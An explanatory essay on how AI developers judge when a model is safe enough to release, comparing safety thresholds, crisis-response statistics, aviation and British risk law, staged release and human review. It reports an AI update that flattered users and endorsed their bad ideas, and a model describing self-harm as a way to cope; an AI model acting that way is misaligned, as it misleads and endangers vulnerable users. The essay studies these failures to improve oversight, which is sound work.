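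OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* likewise calls the company's test results "one part of our decision making". For the most dangerous abilities, Anthropic compares models with thresholds described in words. A model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic admitted that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold, so it treated Opus 5 as if it did and applied the matching protections. That is a good response to uncertainty when the error would be much worse than the burden of the protections.

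A harder threshold concerns models that could help a well-resourced team develop new weapons. Experts rated the feasibility of plans that teams had written with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and no plan scored more than 3 out of 10. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but asked what score would have counted as crossing it. He described Anthropic's assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes", but conceded that they mostly lead to good decisions.

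Outside testing doesn't necessarily fill this gap. The research group METR examined Claude Opus 5.5 over ten working days, mainly to assess whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. Its evidence included five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR (2026) said that its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

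Expert judgement can also catch problems that average test results miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later explained that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results when it released the update, then withdrew it within days. Its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a bad safety result can now stop a launch.

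### Suicidal users of ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis in a given week, along with test results for an updated GPT-5. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the small percentages stand for a great many people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People | Test responses that met OpenAI's standard |
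|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 91%, up from 77% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 92%, up from 27% |

OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. A model that mishandled all of those messages and no others would still handle 99.95% of messages well.

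OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the share of responses that fall short should be lower in ordinary use than the 9% found in the test. With 1.2 million suicidal people a week, a 9% rate would mean that 108,000 got a bad answer, and a rate a tenth as high would mean about 10,800. To estimate the actual rate, OpenAI would need clinicians to grade a random sample of real conversations, with protection for users' privacy.

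The 1.2 million figure is also uncertain. If a detection method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false positives would make up a third of the 0.15%. Whether a response meets the standard is partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who graded responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

A weekly count also doesn't show whether the same people are affected repeatedly. One person may return in crisis for many weeks, and a chatbot that encourages a delusion every evening for a month probably does far more damage than one that gives thirty people one poor answer each. However, many of these users would have been in crisis without ChatGPT. The loss from a bad answer is the difference from what would otherwise have happened. Some people would have called a friend, but others had nobody else to talk to.

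These test results are for a model from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But with hundreds of millions of users, even a tenfold improvement would leave many people affected by errors.

### Tolerable risk in aviation and British law

Aviation regulators set stricter limits for worse failures. A failure in an airliner's systems that would probably destroy the aircraft must have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is one in 10 million for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a failure that mainly makes the crew's work much harder.

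Regulators derived the strictest limit from the accident record of airliners. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which gives a limit of one per billion flight hours for each failure.

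An AI developer could divide up its risk the same way. Suppose a service has a billion conversations a year and its developer will tolerate at most one death a year. If there are ten ways an answer could kill someone, each must occur less than once in 10 billion conversations. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 billion tests without a failure. Aviation has the same problem with software, so regulators require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would be worse, instead of asking for a failure probability for the code itself.

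A system can miss its reliability target if the assumptions behind the target are wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software within a few seconds. When faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, the crews lost control and the crashes killed 346 people.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, a standard known as ALARP, rather than to meet a numerical target. A 1949 case about a miner's death established that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under Learned Hand's formula for negligence, a company could omit a precaution that costs £3 million and prevents £1 million of expected harm. ALARP would require that precaution if a cost had to be ten times the benefit to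 be grossly disproportionate.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, regards a risk of death above roughly 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below roughly 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer must show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

These limits suit a factory with a few thousand neighbours, but not a service with 800 million users, where an annual risk of 1 in a million for each user would mean 800 deaths a year. The regulator's separate guideline for single accidents that kill 50 or more people would not cover chatbot deaths, which would happen one at a time. An AI regulator would therefore need a limit on total deaths as well as on each person's risk.

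### Should AI have numerical limits?

A numerical limit that a developer sets in advance is hard to change once a profitable model is ready. It also lets a regulator hold competing companies to the same standard, and it would answer Mowshowitz's question about what result would have stopped a release.

Opponents reply that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, or perhaps even a hundred. There is no accident record, and a developer that calculates its own risk can usually find assumptions that bring the result below the limit. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise. Companies would state an acceptable level of risk and use it to decide which safeguards each model ability requires, but would base decisions mainly on the abilities, which are easier to measure.

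Even a numerical limit on something measurable needs a rule for handling uncertainty. One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 5.5 was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of the company's development, and Anthropic found that it hadn't. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research there by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If the limit is a doubling, the best estimate is just below it and the upper end is well above it. A developer that hasn't said in advance which of these figures counts can choose after seeing the result.

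Numerical limits make most sense for errors common enough to count, such as bad medical advice, false fraud flags and needless refusals. For catastrophes, I would use them mainly to expose the assumptions in an argument. If a developer's case requires a risk below 1 in a million but its evidence can only support 1 in 1,000, people should know that the developer is relying on judgement to close the gap.

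### What developers can say for averages

Developers have reasonable grounds for publishing averages, because running the same test on each new model shows whether it has got worse, and where. Anthropic traced Fable 5.1's weaker score to a few subjects this way. Experts reading conversations also noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as a way to cope, and Anthropic then updated claude.ai's system prompt before launch.

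Average error rates can be enough to choose between two models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If both error rates fell for the relevant users, the newer model is better on these measures however much weight anyone gives each error, as with the Swedish breast-screening trial. This comparison doesn't show that either model is safe enough for a particular job.

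Publishing the prompts that got past a model's safeguards can also help attackers by showing them how to misuse it. Once test questions are public, they may end up in training data, which makes the test worthless. A developer could avoid both problems by publishing only summary figures: how many failures were minor, serious or grave, how many unrelated scenarios it tested, and how often one user met repeated failures.

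### Options between release and refusal

One option is to give different users different versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Base rates help justify this. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of malicious requests and 1% of the others. If one in 20 security requests from the public is malicious, 83% of the requests it blocks are malicious. If only one in 2,000 requests from approved organisations is malicious, that figure falls to 4%, and the filter mostly blocks legitimate work. The approval process then becomes the weak point, because an attacker who gets through it faces fewer obstacles.

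Human review is the most popular safeguard, but it often works less well than hoped. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced chose correctly only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect.

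The final review of MiDAS fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency allows a rough comparison of real decisions made with and without human involvement. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 that had some human involvement. Human involvement may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups may have contained different cases, and almost half of the accusations were wrong even when staff were involved.

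Reviewers do better if they have to reach their own view. DWP's staff have to, because they don't know which requests its model picked out. Reviewers also need time, information the model lacked, and the authority to overrule it.

Appeals catch errors only in the cases people appeal, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system makes few errors. In 2023 American insurers that run private Medicare plans for older people refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 82% of those. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, but if only a quarter of the other refusals were wrong, about 700,000 mistakes went uncorrected.

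Staged release limits the damage from errors that nobody predicted. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a week and fails badly in one of every million. Full release would cause about 100 bad failures in the first week, while release to 1% of users would cause about one. But the smaller release has a 37% chance of producing none, and the developer would then expand it without having seen the problem. Staged release also does little to reveal harms that build up over months, such as dependence on a chatbot, and it helps little when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back.

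### A decision record for the fraud screen

A developer or department could record the numbers used in its decision on a single page. Here is such a record for the fraud-screening system and its stricter version, per million claimants. In this example, a correct flag is worth £1,000, a review costs £50, and the department tested both versions on 3,000 people it knew to be honest. The original flagged 30 of them and the stricter version flagged six.

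| Entry | Original system | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative: random checks of as many people | Finds 72 fraudsters | Finds 25 fraudsters |
| Base rate | 0.5%, could be 0.1% to 2.2% | Same |
| Selection ratio | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Correct flags and false flags | 4,500 and 9,950 | 3,000 and 1,990 |
| Price of a false flag | £300 if payments continue, £2,000 if they stop | Same |
| Break-even price | £380 | £1,382 |
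| Concentration | 60% of false flags fall on people with irregular earnings | Not yet measured |
| 95% upper bound on the false positive rate | 1.36% | 0.39% |
| Break-even price at that upper bound | £266 | about £680 |

If payments continue during a review, the original system passes on its central estimate but fails at the upper bound, where its break-even price is below £300. The stricter version passes on both. If the department stops payments as soon as the system flags someone, both versions fail, so continued payment has to be a condition of deployment.

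The record also shows that the department should next measure how common fraud is. At a price of £300, the stricter version is worth using only if more than about 0.12% of claimants are committing fraud, and the plausible range extends below that. Checking 5,000 claimants at random would find about 25 fraudsters if the rate is 0.5%, but only about six if it is 0.12%. The department should also measure the stricter version's errors on people with irregular earnings before using it on them. Once it has cleared someone, it should ignore new flags on them for a year.

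The department could start with one region and agree in advance when to stop. At these prices the system does more harm than good if fewer than 27% of its flags are correct. If the share falls below that, overall or among people with irregular earnings, the department should switch the system off for the people affected.
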